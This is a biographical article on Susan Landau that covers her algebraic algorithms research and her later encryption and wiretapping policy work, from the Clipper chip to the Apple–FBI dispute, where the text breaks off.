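# Susan Landau: a career from algebraic algorithms to cybersecurity policy

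## Career in outline and the early work on algebraic algorithms

Susan Landau (born 1954) is an American mathematician and computer scientist who has spent most of her career on public policy for encryption, wiretapping and privacy. She began with fast algebraic algorithms for problems about polynomials and moved into policy in the 1990s. She now works at Tufts University, where she holds a professorship in cybersecurity and policy within the computer science department.

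Landau's policy work deals with encryption, which scrambles a message or file so that only someone with the right key can read it. In public-key cryptography, each user has a published key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key, which is the only key that can decrypt it. Wiretapping means intercepting a communication in transit, whether by police with a court order or by an intruder. Exceptional access is a built-in way for government to read encrypted data under legal authority; critics call it a back door.

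Her main posts were these. "By" marks a year in which she already held the post.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| From 1983 | Wesleyan University | Assistant professor of computer science, within the mathematics department |
| By 1994 | University of Massachusetts Amherst | Faculty member, computer science |
| 1999–2010 | Sun Microsystems | Senior staff engineer, then Distinguished Engineer |
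| 2010–2011 | Radcliffe Institute, Harvard | Fellow |
| 2011–2012 | Harvard University | Visiting scholar, computer science |
| From 2013 | Google | Senior staff privacy analyst, for seven months |
| By 2015 | Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) | Professor of cybersecurity policy |
| By 2018 | Tufts University | Bridge Professor (a joint appointment in international affairs and engineering), later professor in computer science |

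### Training

Landau attended the Bronx High School of Science, where she captained the mathematics team, and then Princeton, where she earned a degree in mathematics in 1976. She began graduate school in mathematics at Cornell. In her second year she tried a graduate course in algorithms, dropped it because she lacked the background, and in the process met John Hopcroft, a theoretical computer scientist. As she told Jeffrey Yost (2023) in *Oral History Interview with Susan Landau*, she had by then concluded that she would not pass the oral examinations in mathematics because of the particular professors involved, and she went to work with Hopcroft. A year later she decided to leave Cornell. Hopcroft pressed her to take her oral examinations first so that she could still write a thesis from elsewhere. She passed them and left with a master's degree in 1979.

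A newspaper article brought her back. *The New York Times* had started a science section, and Landau, who had always half wanted to be a science journalist, set out to write a freelance piece on prime numbers and cryptography. She telephoned Gary Miller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a quote. Miller asked why he could give a newspaper writer such technical answers, and she explained that she had presented his doctoral thesis to two seminars at Cornell the year before. He had been looking for a student who knew both algebra and theoretical computer science, and before the call ended he offered her money to come. Six weeks later she had a place and the funding.

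Landau did her doctorate in the mathematics department because computer science would have required a master's thesis first. Her 1983 degree is therefore in mathematics, though her dissertation was in theoretical computer science. She later thought the computer science department would have served her better, because she had to take mathematics courses when more computer science would have been useful.

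### Factoring with extra numbers

One small equation links most of what Landau did in algebra:

√(5 + 2√6) = √2 + √3

The numbers √(5 + 2√6) and √2 + √3 are equal, since both are positive and squaring either gives 5 + 2√6. If α is this number, then α² − 5 = 2√6, and squaring again gives α⁴ − 10α² + 1 = 0. So α is a root of the polynomial x⁴ − 10x² + 1, and the other roots are √2 − √3, −√2 + √3 and −√2 − √3. In *√2 + √3 Four Different Views* (1998), Landau used this example to explain four of her subjects. She admitted that she had noticed how much it contained only after proving the theorems, and thought she would have proved some of them years earlier if she had examined it fully.

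With rational coefficients the polynomial does not factor. Once √2 is available as a coefficient, it does:

x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = (x² − 2√2x − 1)(x² + 2√2x − 1)

Until 1982, computers had no satisfactory way to find such a factorization, even when the coefficients were rational. The usual method factored the polynomial modulo a prime p (keeping only remainders on division by p), then refined the factors modulo higher and higher powers of p until they matched true factors. It works badly on this polynomial, which splits into factors of degree one or two modulo every prime but does not factor over the rationals. For larger polynomials of the same family, and products of them, the computer must recombine many small factors by trial, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

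In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász removed the trial and error. They still factored modulo a power of p, but then took one of the resulting factors and treated the polynomials compatible with it as points of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. They searched the lattice for a point close to the origin, which is a polynomial with small coefficients and leads to a true factor. The method runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

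Landau had been working on the same problem, but others solved it first. That spring she was taking a course from Richard Zippel, who showed the class Leopold Kronecker's nineteenth-century method for reducing the factoring of polynomials over a larger number field, such as the one generated by √2, to factoring over the rationals. Landau raised her hand and said that polynomials over such fields must then also be factorable in polynomial time. Zippel disagreed, and they argued until he asked if he could teach his class, but at the end of the hour he told her she was right.

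The reduction works as follows in the example. Replace x by x − 2√2 in the polynomial, and multiply the result by its twin, in which −√2 stands wherever √2 stood. The square roots cancel, and what remains has whole-number coefficients:

(x⁴ − 10x² + 1)(x⁴ − 42x² + 225)

The new algorithm finds these two factors. Undoing the shift in each factor and taking its greatest common divisor with the original polynomial gives x² + 2√2x − 1 from the first and x² − 2√2x − 1 from the second. Without the shift, the product would be the square of the original polynomial, which would not separate the factors. Landau's argument in class became her first paper and supplied the tool for the rest of the thesis.

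### A test for solvability by radicals

Equations of degree two, three and four have formulas that give their solutions using arithmetic and square, cube and higher roots. An equation is solvable by radicals if its solutions can be written this way. Some equations of degree five or higher, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, are not.

Évariste Galois, who died in 1832 at the age of twenty, found the criterion for when an equation is solvable by radicals. The permutations of the roots that preserve every algebraic relation with rational coefficients among them form the equation's Galois group. The equation is solvable by radicals exactly when this group is solvable, meaning that it can be broken down in stages, each of them commutative (the order of two operations makes no difference). Landau's thesis, *On Computing Galois Groups and Its Application to Solvability by Radicals* (1983), opens with a passage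 in which Galois wrote that "the calculations are impractical." The Galois group of an equation of degree n can have n! elements, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for degree 20.

Landau and Miller found a way to answer the question without computing the whole group.

1. Take one root α of the polynomial and factor the polynomial over Q(α), the field of all numbers that arithmetic can produce from α and the rationals. The earlier result makes this fast.
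2. Use the factors to sort the roots into blocks. A block is a set of roots that each permutation in the group either maps onto itself or moves entirely off itself. For x⁴ − 10x² + 1, the roots √2 + √3 and √2 − √3 form one.
3. Read off an intermediate field from the block. The polynomial with just these two roots is x² − 2√2x − 1, and its coefficients generate Q(√2), which lies between the rationals and Q(α).
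4. Always choose the smallest possible block, and repeat, until there is a tower of fields from the rationals up to Q(α) with no room for a further field between neighbors. For degree n the tower has at most log₂ n steps. The equation is solvable by radicals exactly when every step is.
5. Compute the Galois group of each step separately, and stop the computation if it exceeds a time limit.

The time limit depends on a theorem that was new at the time. When no further field fits between two neighboring fields, the group of that step is primitive, meaning that its only blocks are single roots and the full set. In 1982 Péter Pálfy (spelled "Patty" in the transcript of Yost's interview) proved that a solvable primitive group on n elements has at most 24^(−1/3) · n^3.24399 members. For n = 20, the bound is about 5,760. A simple method can compute a group within this bound in polynomial time, and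 a standard routine then checks whether it is solvable. If the time runs out, the group is too large to be solvable, so the answer is no.

For x⁴ − 10x² + 1, each of the two steps adds one square root and has a group of two elements, so the equation is solvable by radicals. For x⁵ − x − 1, there are no intermediate fields, because blocks have equal sizes and five is prime. The group of the single step contains all 120 permutations of the five roots, which exceeds Pálfy's bound of about 64 for n = 5, so the equation is not solvable by radicals. If a fifth-degree equation had a group consisting of the 60 even permutations, the group would fall under that bound, and the routine check on the finished group would be needed to show that the equation is not solvable.

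Landau proved the factoring result around April 1982 and defended the thesis early in 1983; the joint paper with Miller followed in 1985. The theorem settled what was possible in principle but was far from a usable program, as Landau acknowledged. Her bound for computing the group includes the group's size raised to more than the ninth power, and she wrote that she hesitated to claim it was practical. The method also does not determine the Galois group or even its size. For an equation that passes the solvability test, the thesis gives the roots as a chain of short instructions, each using the results of earlier ones, because a written-out formula might be too long to produce in polynomial time. Arvind and Kurur (2006) extended the test from solvable groups to a wider family in *A Polynomial Time Nilpotence Test for Galois Groups and Related Results*.

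### Taking polynomials apart by composition

Substituting one polynomial into another produces a composition. The running example, x⁴ − 10x² + 1, comes from substituting y = x² into y² − 10y + 1. The decomposition problem is to find the two original polynomials from the result alone. Earlier methods relied on factoring and ran into the same exponential recombination of pieces.

In 1989, Landau and the computer scientist Dexter Kozen published a method for decomposing polynomials without factoring. Suppose a polynomial f of degree 4 equals g(h(x)), where g and h both have degree 2 and leading coefficient 1. Then h can be taken to be x² + bx, since g can absorb any constant. The two highest terms of f are those of h², x⁴ + 2bx³. In the example, f has no x³ term, so b = 0 and h = x², and g follows by division. In general, the top few coefficients of f determine the coefficients of h one after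 another. The main restriction is that, in arithmetic modulo a prime p, p must not divide the degree of g, because the procedure divides by that degree. With fast multiplication, the method takes on the order of n² log n steps for a polynomial of degree n. According to *Giesbrecht's algorithm, the HFE cryptosystem* (2016), this was the first published polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, and Gutierrez, Recio and Ruiz de Velasco reached the result separately.

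They also proved a structural theorem that identifies which blocks of roots correspond to a decomposition. For example, the roots of x⁴ − 10x² + 1 fall into pairs in three ways, one for each of the fields Q(√2), Q(√3) and Q(√6). A pairing can give a decomposition only if both pairs have the same rational sum. Only the pairing for Q(√6) meets this condition. It pairs each root with its negative, so both sums are 0, whereas the pairs for Q(√2) have the sums 2√2 and −2√2.

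Landau had come to the problem from computer algebra, but it also had a use in cryptography. A 1985 proposal based a public-key cipher on polynomial composition. Degrees multiply under composition, so two secret polynomials of modest degree produce a public one of high degree, which an outsider would have to decompose to read the messages. In *Timesharing Dexter*, Landau concluded that the theorem makes composition a poor candidate for such systems because the polynomial can be decomposed quickly. Her conclusion holds for a cipher that publishes the composed polynomial unchanged. If a designer disguised it first, for instance by reducing its exponents, the algorithm would not apply directly. Kozen, Landau and Zippel (1996) later extended the work beyond polynomials in *Decomposition of Algebraic Functions*.

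### Landau's algorithm for nested radicals

The left side of √(5 + 2√6) = √2 + √3 is a nested radical, a root sign inside another root sign. The right side has one layer fewer, and to pass from left to right is to denest. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published much harder examples, among them

∛(∛2 − 1) = ∛(1/9) − ∛(2/9) + ∛(4/9)

but no method for finding them. With the arrival of computer algebra programs, which tend to produce the ugly form, a method became worth having.

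A method for denesting square roots already existed. In 1985, Hopcroft and three colleagues had shown that √(a + b√r) denests into plain square roots exactly when a² − b²r is a perfect square in the field one starts from. For √(5 + 2√6), this value is 25 − 24 = 1, so the root denests. Zippel had a method that also worked for some cube roots, but it took some lucky guessing to find the right multiplier. For example, 5 + 2√6 is not the square of any number made from √6 and rationals, but twice that number is, since 2(5 + 2√6) = (2 + √6)². Dividing 2 + √6 by √2 then gives √(5 + 2√6) = √2 + √3. While reading Zippel's paper, Landau thought that there was a problem in it, or that she could do better.

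Landau computed the fields inside Q(α) for one nested radical after another, and each time they matched a denesting. This led her to a theorem about the splitting field, the smallest field containing all the roots of the polynomial that α satisfies. If the starting field contains all roots of unity (numbers some power of which equals 1), an expression for α with the fewest possible layers of roots exists inside the splitting field. Her algorithm computes that field and its Galois group, breaks the group into the shortest series of commutative stages, and turns each stage into a layer of roots. For √(5 + 2√6), the group has four elements and is commutative, so one layer is enough.

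A computer cannot add infinitely many roots of unity to a field, so the practical version of the algorithm adds a single suitable one, and its result may have one more layer of nesting than the minimum. A variant reaches the minimum by adding a root of unity of higher order, chosen partly according to how the input is written. Both versions write the root of unity as a single symbol, although it may itself be deeply nested when written in radicals.

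Landau presented the algorithm in 1989 and published the full version in 1992. Yost, in his interview, calls it the first algorithm for deciding which nested radicals can be denested. This description is fair for radicals in general, if one accepts the symbol for roots of unity, but Landau described the general problem as still open in *How to Tangle with a Nested Radical* (1994). Her method takes exponential time, because the splitting field can have degree n!, and she judged it useful only for radicals of small degree. By 1994, Horng and Huang had found a minimum-depth version that did not depend on how the input was written, but their root of unity could be of exponentially large order. Johannes Blömer had found an efficient method for real radicals with two layers, like Ramanujan's. Nobody had an efficient method that reached the minimum depth for three or more layers.

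### Wesleyan

Most of this work after the thesis dates from Landau's years at Wesleyan, a small university in Connecticut. She chose it in 1983 after a short search because she liked the people, wanted a smaller place after Cornell and MIT, and her husband, the complexity theorist Neil Immerman, had found a colleague he wanted to work with at Yale. At Wesleyan she was also able to teach a course on the social aspects of computing, for which she assigned Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's classic article on privacy. She told Yost that neither she nor Immerman thought hard enough about what would come next. Yale did not then give tenure to its junior faculty, and she would be working largely alone, which would make her next job harder to find.

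Landau did have some opportunities. Richard Karp, a leading complexity theorist, encouraged her to apply for a semester at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute. In her last year of eligibility, she won a postdoctoral fellowship from the National Science Foundation, which she began half-time so she could combine research with caring for small children. But collaborating remotely was harder before video calls and fast email. She and a colleague in England started one joint project only because she was visiting him, and they finished it at a distance.

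She felt the isolation most in cryptography. She had written about its politics for fellow mathematicians, and her work with Kozen had produced a technical result relevant to the field. Going further would have required colleagues who worked on the subject, and she said that at Wesleyan she did not have "the right kind of colleagues to do it with."

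## Entering encryption policy and eleven years at Sun Microsystems

Landau's interest in policy went back to her student years. As an undergraduate she took a course in constitutional law, and at MIT she took one from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who wrote critically about how people used computers. She had already read his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

In 1981 Landau attended a student meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons, and met one of its founders, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. He had joined the wartime atomic bomb project because he feared that Nazi Germany might build a bomb first. When he learned that the Germans had not succeeded, he left Los Alamos, the only scientist to do so, and turned to medical uses of radiation. Landau told Yost that she learned from him that she needs to know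 why she is doing a piece of work, because she has to reconsider it if the circumstances change. This rule has led her to leave positions and pass up things that would have helped her career.

She later spent a weekend interviewing Rotblat and wrote a profile, which one editor after another rejected. Six years later, he won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* then accepted the profile, and *Scientific American* ran a shorter version.

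### Two articles on secrecy and research

Landau's first policy article began as a proposal to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* for a survey of primes and cryptography. The mathematician Ron Graham replied that many people already knew about public-key cryptography, so she offered to cover the policy issues too, and he agreed.

Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983) described how the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks foreign ones, had tried to gain some control over academic cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the organizers of a conference that publishing cryptographic results might violate arms-export law; the agency claimed he had written as a private citizen. In 1980 the National Science Foundation cited "national security reasons" when it declined to fund part of the research of Leonard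 Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, the first workable public-key cipher. The NSA's director then telephoned Adleman and offered to pay for the work, which raised the question of whether the agency might classify it.

In 1981 a study group of mostly academics approved a two-year trial in which researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. By the time Landau wrote, the agency had received 35 papers and suggested minor changes to two. She thought it was too early to tell whether the arrangement was discouraging research. She accepted that open publication might make the NSA's job harder, but pointed out that nothing prevented researchers abroad from pursuing the same questions.

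Her second article described a method for proving one's identity without revealing any secret information. In a simplified version, a cardholder keeps a secret number s and publishes i = 1/s², calculated modulo a large number n that nobody knows how to factor. To prove who she is, she picks a random number r and sends r². The checker then asks for either r or r × s. If she sends r, its square must equal the number she already sent. If she sends r × s, its square multiplied by i must equal that number. Because r is random and new each time, neither answer reveals s. An impostor can prepare for only one of the two requests, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million.

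Three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, applied for a US patent on such a scheme in July 1986. They lectured on the work that summer in Israel, Europe and the United States. Landau recounted in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988) that the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order in January 1987 at the Army's request, three days before its deadline for doing so. The inventors had to warn every American who had seen the work that disclosing it could mean two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both.

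Colleagues made telephone calls, a *New York Times* reporter prepared a story, and the government lifted the order. Landau blamed bureaucracy. The patent application included the phrase "potential military applications," which required the Patent Office to send it to the defense agencies, and the Army's evaluators had not known that the inventors were foreigners or that the work was already public. She also concluded that the NSA had apparently intervened on the researchers' side, although nobody would confirm it. To report the story, she had to call fellow researchers she knew and question them as a journalist, which she found awkward.

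### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a secure telephone for the mass market. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government had published in 1977 and that investigators could not easily break. On April 16, 1993, the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. Clipper would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key. This arrangement is called key escrow. Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994), in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, laid out the procedure:

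1. Two telephones agree on a session key, an 80-bit number for that call alone.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own permanent key and attaches the chip's identifying number. The telephone transmits this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, ahead of the conversation.
3. The chips encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA kept secret.
4. Officers with legal authority for a wiretap record the call and send the tape to the FBI, where a special processor reads the identifying number from the access field.
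5. The FBI asks two escrow agents for their halves of that chip's permanent key. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the other a division of the Treasury.
6. The processor combines the halves, recovers the session key and decrypts the call. With the permanent key it can do the same for any other call made with that chip.

The halves combine bit by bit, giving a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree (1010 and 0110 give 1100), so neither agent could work out the key alone.

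The scheme depended on tamper-resistant hardware, because a software copy of Skipjack without the access field would have locked investigators out. By industry estimates, the chip would add about $60 to the price of a finished product. In 1994 Matthew Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, later one of Landau's regular co-authors, found a way around the hardware by constructing a false access field that the receiving device would accept but investigators could not use. His method suited email better than the secure telephones of the day.

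### The ACM study

The U.S. Public Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, was new when Clipper appeared. Its chair, Barbara Simons, thought of an expert study within days of the announcement. Landau had by then moved to Amherst, where a position she had expected fell through, and Simons suggested that she be the study's staff member. Landau was ten years past her doctorate and had research grants and many papers, so she considered the job a step down, but she took it because it looked interesting.

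At the first meeting she handed out a sheet of the members' addresses and telephone numbers. By the second, the panel had decided that she should write the report herself instead of compiling chapters by other people, so she became its first author. ACM (1994) confirmed that she coordinated the work and did most of the writing.

Several members had a direct stake in the subject. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, ran the agency's technical support for key escrow. Scott Charney headed the Justice Department's computer crime unit. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and the panel's chair, Stephen Kent of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, were among the outside experts NIST had invited to examine Skipjack. David Sobel was counsel to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key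 cryptography, worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The others were Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International, Anthony Lauck of Digital Equipment Corporation and Douglas Miller of the Software Publishers Association.

Landau and colleagues published the report on June 30, 1994, after ten months. They stated in the preface that they had reached no conclusion about whether Clipper was appropriate, and they ended with a chapter of questions for the public to debate. They agreed that the country needed strong cryptography. They disagreed partly about harms, such as how much crime encryption would hide, and partly about how to weigh protection from criminals against protection from eavesdroppers, including the government.

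Landau told Yost that the report was particularly divisive and that the panel toned it down in places so that everyone could sign it. The discussion of privacy, for example, lists three undisputed facts: the government would have access to the keys, the NSA had designed the system, and the cipher was secret. The next sentence is "There agreement ends." The claims of supporters and opponents follow side by side, with no judgment about which are right.

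The report nevertheless contained evidence that both camps could use. The FBI credited its wiretaps with contributing to 7,324 convictions between 1985 and 1991. Nationwide, however, investigators intercepted about 400,000 conversations in 1968 and over 1.7 million in 1993, while the number of incriminating ones stayed between 200,000 and 400,000 a year. On exports, the panel cited a count of 152 foreign products using DES, a cipher that American companies generally could not sell abroad for keeping messages confidential. One small firm had lost seven contracts worth a million dollars in a year.

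The panel also questioned the government's description of Clipper as "voluntary." It argued that if the aim was to keep wiretaps useful, Clipper could succeed only if competing secure telephones disappeared. AT&T had already withdrawn its DES model after the government approached the company.

It was the parent committee, USACM, that explicitly urged the administration to withdraw Clipper, in a statement released the same day (USACM 1994). The statement drew on the study and also called on the administration to begin an open review of encryption policy. It objected to secret ciphers and predicted that few other countries would adopt a standard whose keys the US government held.

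### Did the report help end Clipper?

Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, credited the report in a 2024 profile of Landau with contributing to the government's decision to abandon Clipper. It is hard to show more than a modest contribution, because opposition was already broad. In January 1994, more than three dozen cryptographers and other experts had urged President Clinton to drop the plan, in a letter coordinated by CPSR (1994), an association of computer professionals. Public comments to NIST had also been overwhelmingly negative, but NIST had approved the standard anyway.

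Three weeks after the report appeared, Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that the administration wanted to work with industry on a voluntary escrow system that could run in software and would not rely on a secret cipher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, announced a White House retreat in a message that Weaver (1994) passed on in *Clipper news*. Senator Leahy (1994) saw "no change in policy" in his *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, since the administration had said the same things in February and still supported Clipper for telephones. Later events fit his reading better. Twenty-one months after Clipper was announced, an article from the Computing Research Association still treated it as an ongoing dispute. In 1995 the administration made a further proposal, which critics attacked as "Clipper II," according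 to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes (2005).

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four causes that scholars have proposed for the end of key escrow: growing public knowledge of cryptography, constitutional challenges, conflict over domestic legislation, and industry's fear of losing foreign markets. Scholars have done little to establish how much each one mattered. The ACM study plausibly contributed to public knowledge and to industry's fear, since it explained the technology to outsiders and documented lost sales. None of these scholars has traced a government decision to the study.

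### *Privacy on the Line*

After the study, Diffie suggested to Landau that they take a few months and rewrite it "properly as a book." She had doubts, and then he did too. One day he sent her a device for encrypting telephone calls. Their conversations did not need it, but he wanted her to learn what the technology was like by using it. MIT Press published *Privacy on the Line: The Politics of Wiretapping and Encryption* in 1998 and a revised edition in 2007.

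The book answers a case the government had been making since Clipper. In February 1994, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) acknowledged that encryption protected business secrets and personal privacy, but warned that terrorists and drug dealers could use it too. The FBI held that some investigations were impossible without wiretaps, especially those into organized crime, drug trafficking and official corruption, where much of the crime is hidden. Most of the world's messages were then unencrypted, so intelligence agencies could sort traffic as it passed and pick out what mattered. Their officials worried that even a weak cipher, if enough people used it, would make that sorting much harder. Key escrow was meant to give the public strong encryption while still letting the government wiretap suspects and sort traffic.

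Diffie and Landau surveyed the technology and politics of such schemes and concluded, according to a summary in Communications of the ACM, that the benefits to law enforcement did not justify the threats to privacy and security. If built-in access also weakens security, the public loses some safety as well as privacy, so the dispute is no longer about trading one for the other. The panel had already given part of the reasoning when it observed that perhaps no country depended more on electronic communications than the United States, or had more to lose from intruders.

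Landau has since said she could now write the book much better. She also thinks the title is too broad, because the book covers the privacy of communications, not privacy in general. The book won awards and got an hour on national radio. Six or eight months after publication, while Landau was still looking for an academic job, Diffie called and asked, "When can you start?" He had persuaded Sun to hire her and let her work from home in western Massachusetts, which was unusual at the time.

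### Tasks and titles at Sun

Landau joined Sun in 1999 and became a Distinguished Engineer later in her time there, though she didn't give the year when she spoke to Yost. She marked the promotion by buying several volumes of hearings from the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate inquiry into abuses by US intelligence agencies. At first she flew to California for about ten days every two or three months. After the promotion she made shorter, more frequent visits, and went home after each one to think over what she had heard.

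Sun hired her to spend a third of her time on technical subjects she chose, a third on technical subjects that interested the company, and a third on policy. Within about five years she was spending nearly all of it on policy. Her publication list, *Cryptography and Cryptography Policy*, shows some of the overlap between her technical and policy work. In those years she wrote several articles explaining DES and its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, to mathematicians, including one in 2004 on the algebra behind the new cipher. She also worked on the 2006 report about wiretapping internet calls.

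Sun's managers also gave Landau other assignments, often due within weeks. In 2001 the director of Sun's laboratories put her in charge of a security review for the Liberty Alliance, partly to give her a new focus after a year of illness. The alliance, a group of companies, universities and government bodies, was writing standards for logging in across many websites. Microsoft was building a centralized system for the same purpose. Liberty's decentralized design let several organizations each hold part of a user's identity information and vouch for the user to the others. Sun, then in open conflict with Microsoft, had both a commercial and a technical interest in the project.

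Landau had to decide which experts to invite and what they should examine, and then write up the results. The standards documents were so rough that she first wrote her own description of what Liberty did, to spare the reviewers from reading them. As the alliance prepared its second version, Sun's representatives realized that European officials would press them about security and privacy and asked her for another review within six weeks. She taught herself much of the formal side of privacy for these reviews, including the fair information practices, a set of principles for handling personal data.

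At a technical meeting, a speaker criticized the Liberty standards for an exploitable hole. Landau was disturbed, but thought the right fix was a policy or a law. For example, an airline and a hotel that both accept a customer's login from the same bank might compare records and build a joint profile of the customer. Engineers could try to make the matching impossible, which would add some complexity, or the contract between the companies could forbid it. Landau and colleagues at Sun answered the critics in a paper, probably *Achieving Privacy in a Federated Identity Management System* (2009). She told Yost that she has since asked of each problem whether law, policy or technology is the right way to handle it.

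A contract can restrain a business partner who can be identified and sued, but not an intruder who has no intention of obeying it. This difference helps explain how Landau could accept a legal remedy for Liberty while rejecting key escrow, whose legal safeguards bound government officers but could not stop a thief who got hold of the keys.

Her other large project concerned digital rights management, the software that controls how people copy and play music, films and books. She was looking for something new and approached Greg Papadopoulos, Sun's chief technology officer, who was several levels above her and had strong opinions on the subject. She began with a background paper on the history of copyright and rights management. Together they then drew up Sun's principles on rights management and established Project DReaM. They did not clear the policy with Sun's public policy staff because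 they reasoned that the chief technology officer was responsible for deciding what made sense for the company.

Landau said the principles caused "quite a lot of noise." One media customer called the Sun team "dot commies." At a meeting with media companies, one of her more technical colleagues upset the visitors. She spoke next and calmed them, and they took her for a lawyer. She briefed officials in Washington and Brussels on the policy, and remained proud of it because few technology companies would have taken that position at the time.

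Sun began laying people off about a year after Landau arrived, when the dot-com boom collapsed, and it never fully recovered. At a meeting in the fall of 2008, she could see from senior staff's faces that the company would not last long. She listed the people who might write her academic references, then decided to stay to the end because she liked the place and was in the middle of another book. Oracle's purchase of Sun ended the company in January 2010, and she delivered the manuscript at the end of March.

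## Judging proposals for government access to communications

While still at Sun, Landau began writing with Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Matt Blaze, who had moved to the University of Pennsylvania. Peter Neumann, a colleague from the Clipper panel, had asked her for a magazine column. She had a good sense of what she wanted to say, but thought it would be more fun to write it with Bellovin and Blaze, whom she had never worked with. In *The real national-security needs for VoIP*, Bellovin, Blaze and Landau (2005) warned that a new federal rule would put the FBI in the middle of designing internet telephone services.

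The three have judged proposals of this kind together ever since. They gather people who know the system, work out what engineers would have to build and who else could exploit it, and publish where decision-makers will read it. In 2007 they met at a cryptography conference to plan a response to the Protect America Act, which expanded surveillance without individual warrants. Their 2008 paper warned that intruders or dishonest insiders could misuse the collection equipment.

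Landau gradually moved from engineering magazines to law reviews because she needed to reach lawyers. Law students choose what these journals publish, and authors send a paper to 20 or 30 of them at once. Landau told Yost that this system seems crazy to scientists. One journal asked her to explain how to convert a rate per millisecond to a rate per day. She supplied the arithmetic and said that she and her co-authors would be "mortified" to see it in a footnote.

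### Wiretapping internet calls

The rule they had attacked in the column extended the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires US telephone companies to build their networks so that police can wiretap them. In *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* (2005), Landau wrote that companies had previously decided for themselves how to accommodate a wiretap, but under CALEA the government took part in designing the equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary telephones. The FBI wanted it to cover every kind of internet call.

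Landau assembled nine authors to examine the technical risks. They included Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and Clinton Brooks, the retired NSA official who had supported key escrow on the Clipper panel. Their report came out in June 2006, days after an appeals court upheld the FCC's rule, according to Computerworld's *Internet pioneers warn of VOIP wiretapping problems*.

*Security Implications of Applying the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2006) begins by explaining why telephone wiretaps work. Every call to or from a fixed line passes through one switch, which the telephone company owns and guards. Under the act (CALEA), the switch treats a tapped call as a conference call with a silent extra listener, and the company's own employees turn on the tap.

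An internet call has no such switch. Suppose Alice, in a Boston café, calls Bob, in a Paris hotel. Her calling service contacts his, and together they find the two computers' current internet addresses. The conversation then travels directly between the computers, through routers run by the companies that connect the café and the hotel. Those companies carry the voices without knowing whose they are, since it is the calling services, which do not carry the voices, that know who is talking.

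To tap the call, one of the calling services would have to order a router, while the call was being set up, to start recording. That service might be a foreign company with no relationship to the café's internet provider, so the provider would have no good way to tell whether the order was genuine. An hour later Alice might call from an office, through another router and under another account name.

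Catching every such call would therefore require a large share of the internet's routers to accept remote commands to copy traffic. Anyone who could forge these commands, or break into a machine that issued them, could also listen. About 1,300 American internet providers had fewer than 100 employees and probably lacked the expertise to protect such a system. The alternative was to make internet calls as fixed and centralized as telephone calls, which would remove the flexibility that made them useful.

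The authors accepted that police could safely tap some internet calls. If a caller stayed in one place, with a fixed address and a large provider, the tap would resemble one on a telephone. They also acknowledged that defense networks combined interception with adequate security, but doubted that other countries would cooperate in building such a network for the public. They attributed the difficulty to the FBI's wish to capture every call covered by a court order. Intelligence agencies settle for what they can get at reasonable cost, and the authors thought the same approach might work well for police.

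The report did not overturn the FCC's rule. The authors also judged that telephone companies controlled their wiretapping equipment well enough, which later looked too generous. They knew of one serious failure, in Greece, where someone had activated dormant wiretapping software at Vodafone and sent government ministers' calls to prepaid phones, but they treated it as an exception.

### *Keys Under Doormats*

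By 2014 the dispute had shifted from calls to encryption. Apple was encrypting the contents of iPhones by default, and more messaging services were adopting end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. The FBI's director, James Comey, warned that investigations were "going dark", meaning that agents could get a warrant and still be unable to read the data it covered.

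In July 2015, Landau, Bellovin, Blaze and twelve other computer scientists replied in *Keys Under Doormats*. The government had published no design, so they asked what any system of exceptional access would require.

Many services had begun to use a fresh key for each conversation and delete it afterward, so that someone who stole today's key could not read last month's messages. Exceptional access would undo this protection, because somebody would have to keep a way to recover the old keys. It would also add complexity, and complex systems have more flaws. Whoever held the recovery keys would become a prime target for attackers. The authors also asked on what grounds a company could refuse China access if the United States could demand it.

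This reasoning shows that access has drawbacks under any design, but not how serious they would be under a design nobody has proposed. In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to seek legislation. Admirers of the paper credit it with influencing the decision, though technology companies had raised the same objections with the White House that spring.

### Apple and the FBI

On December 2, 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone used by one of them, and a judge invoked the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to help the FBI unlock it. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between guesses. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the operating system that removed these protections and allowed guesses to be entered electronically. A computer could then try all 10,000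 four-digit passcodes in less than fifteen minutes.

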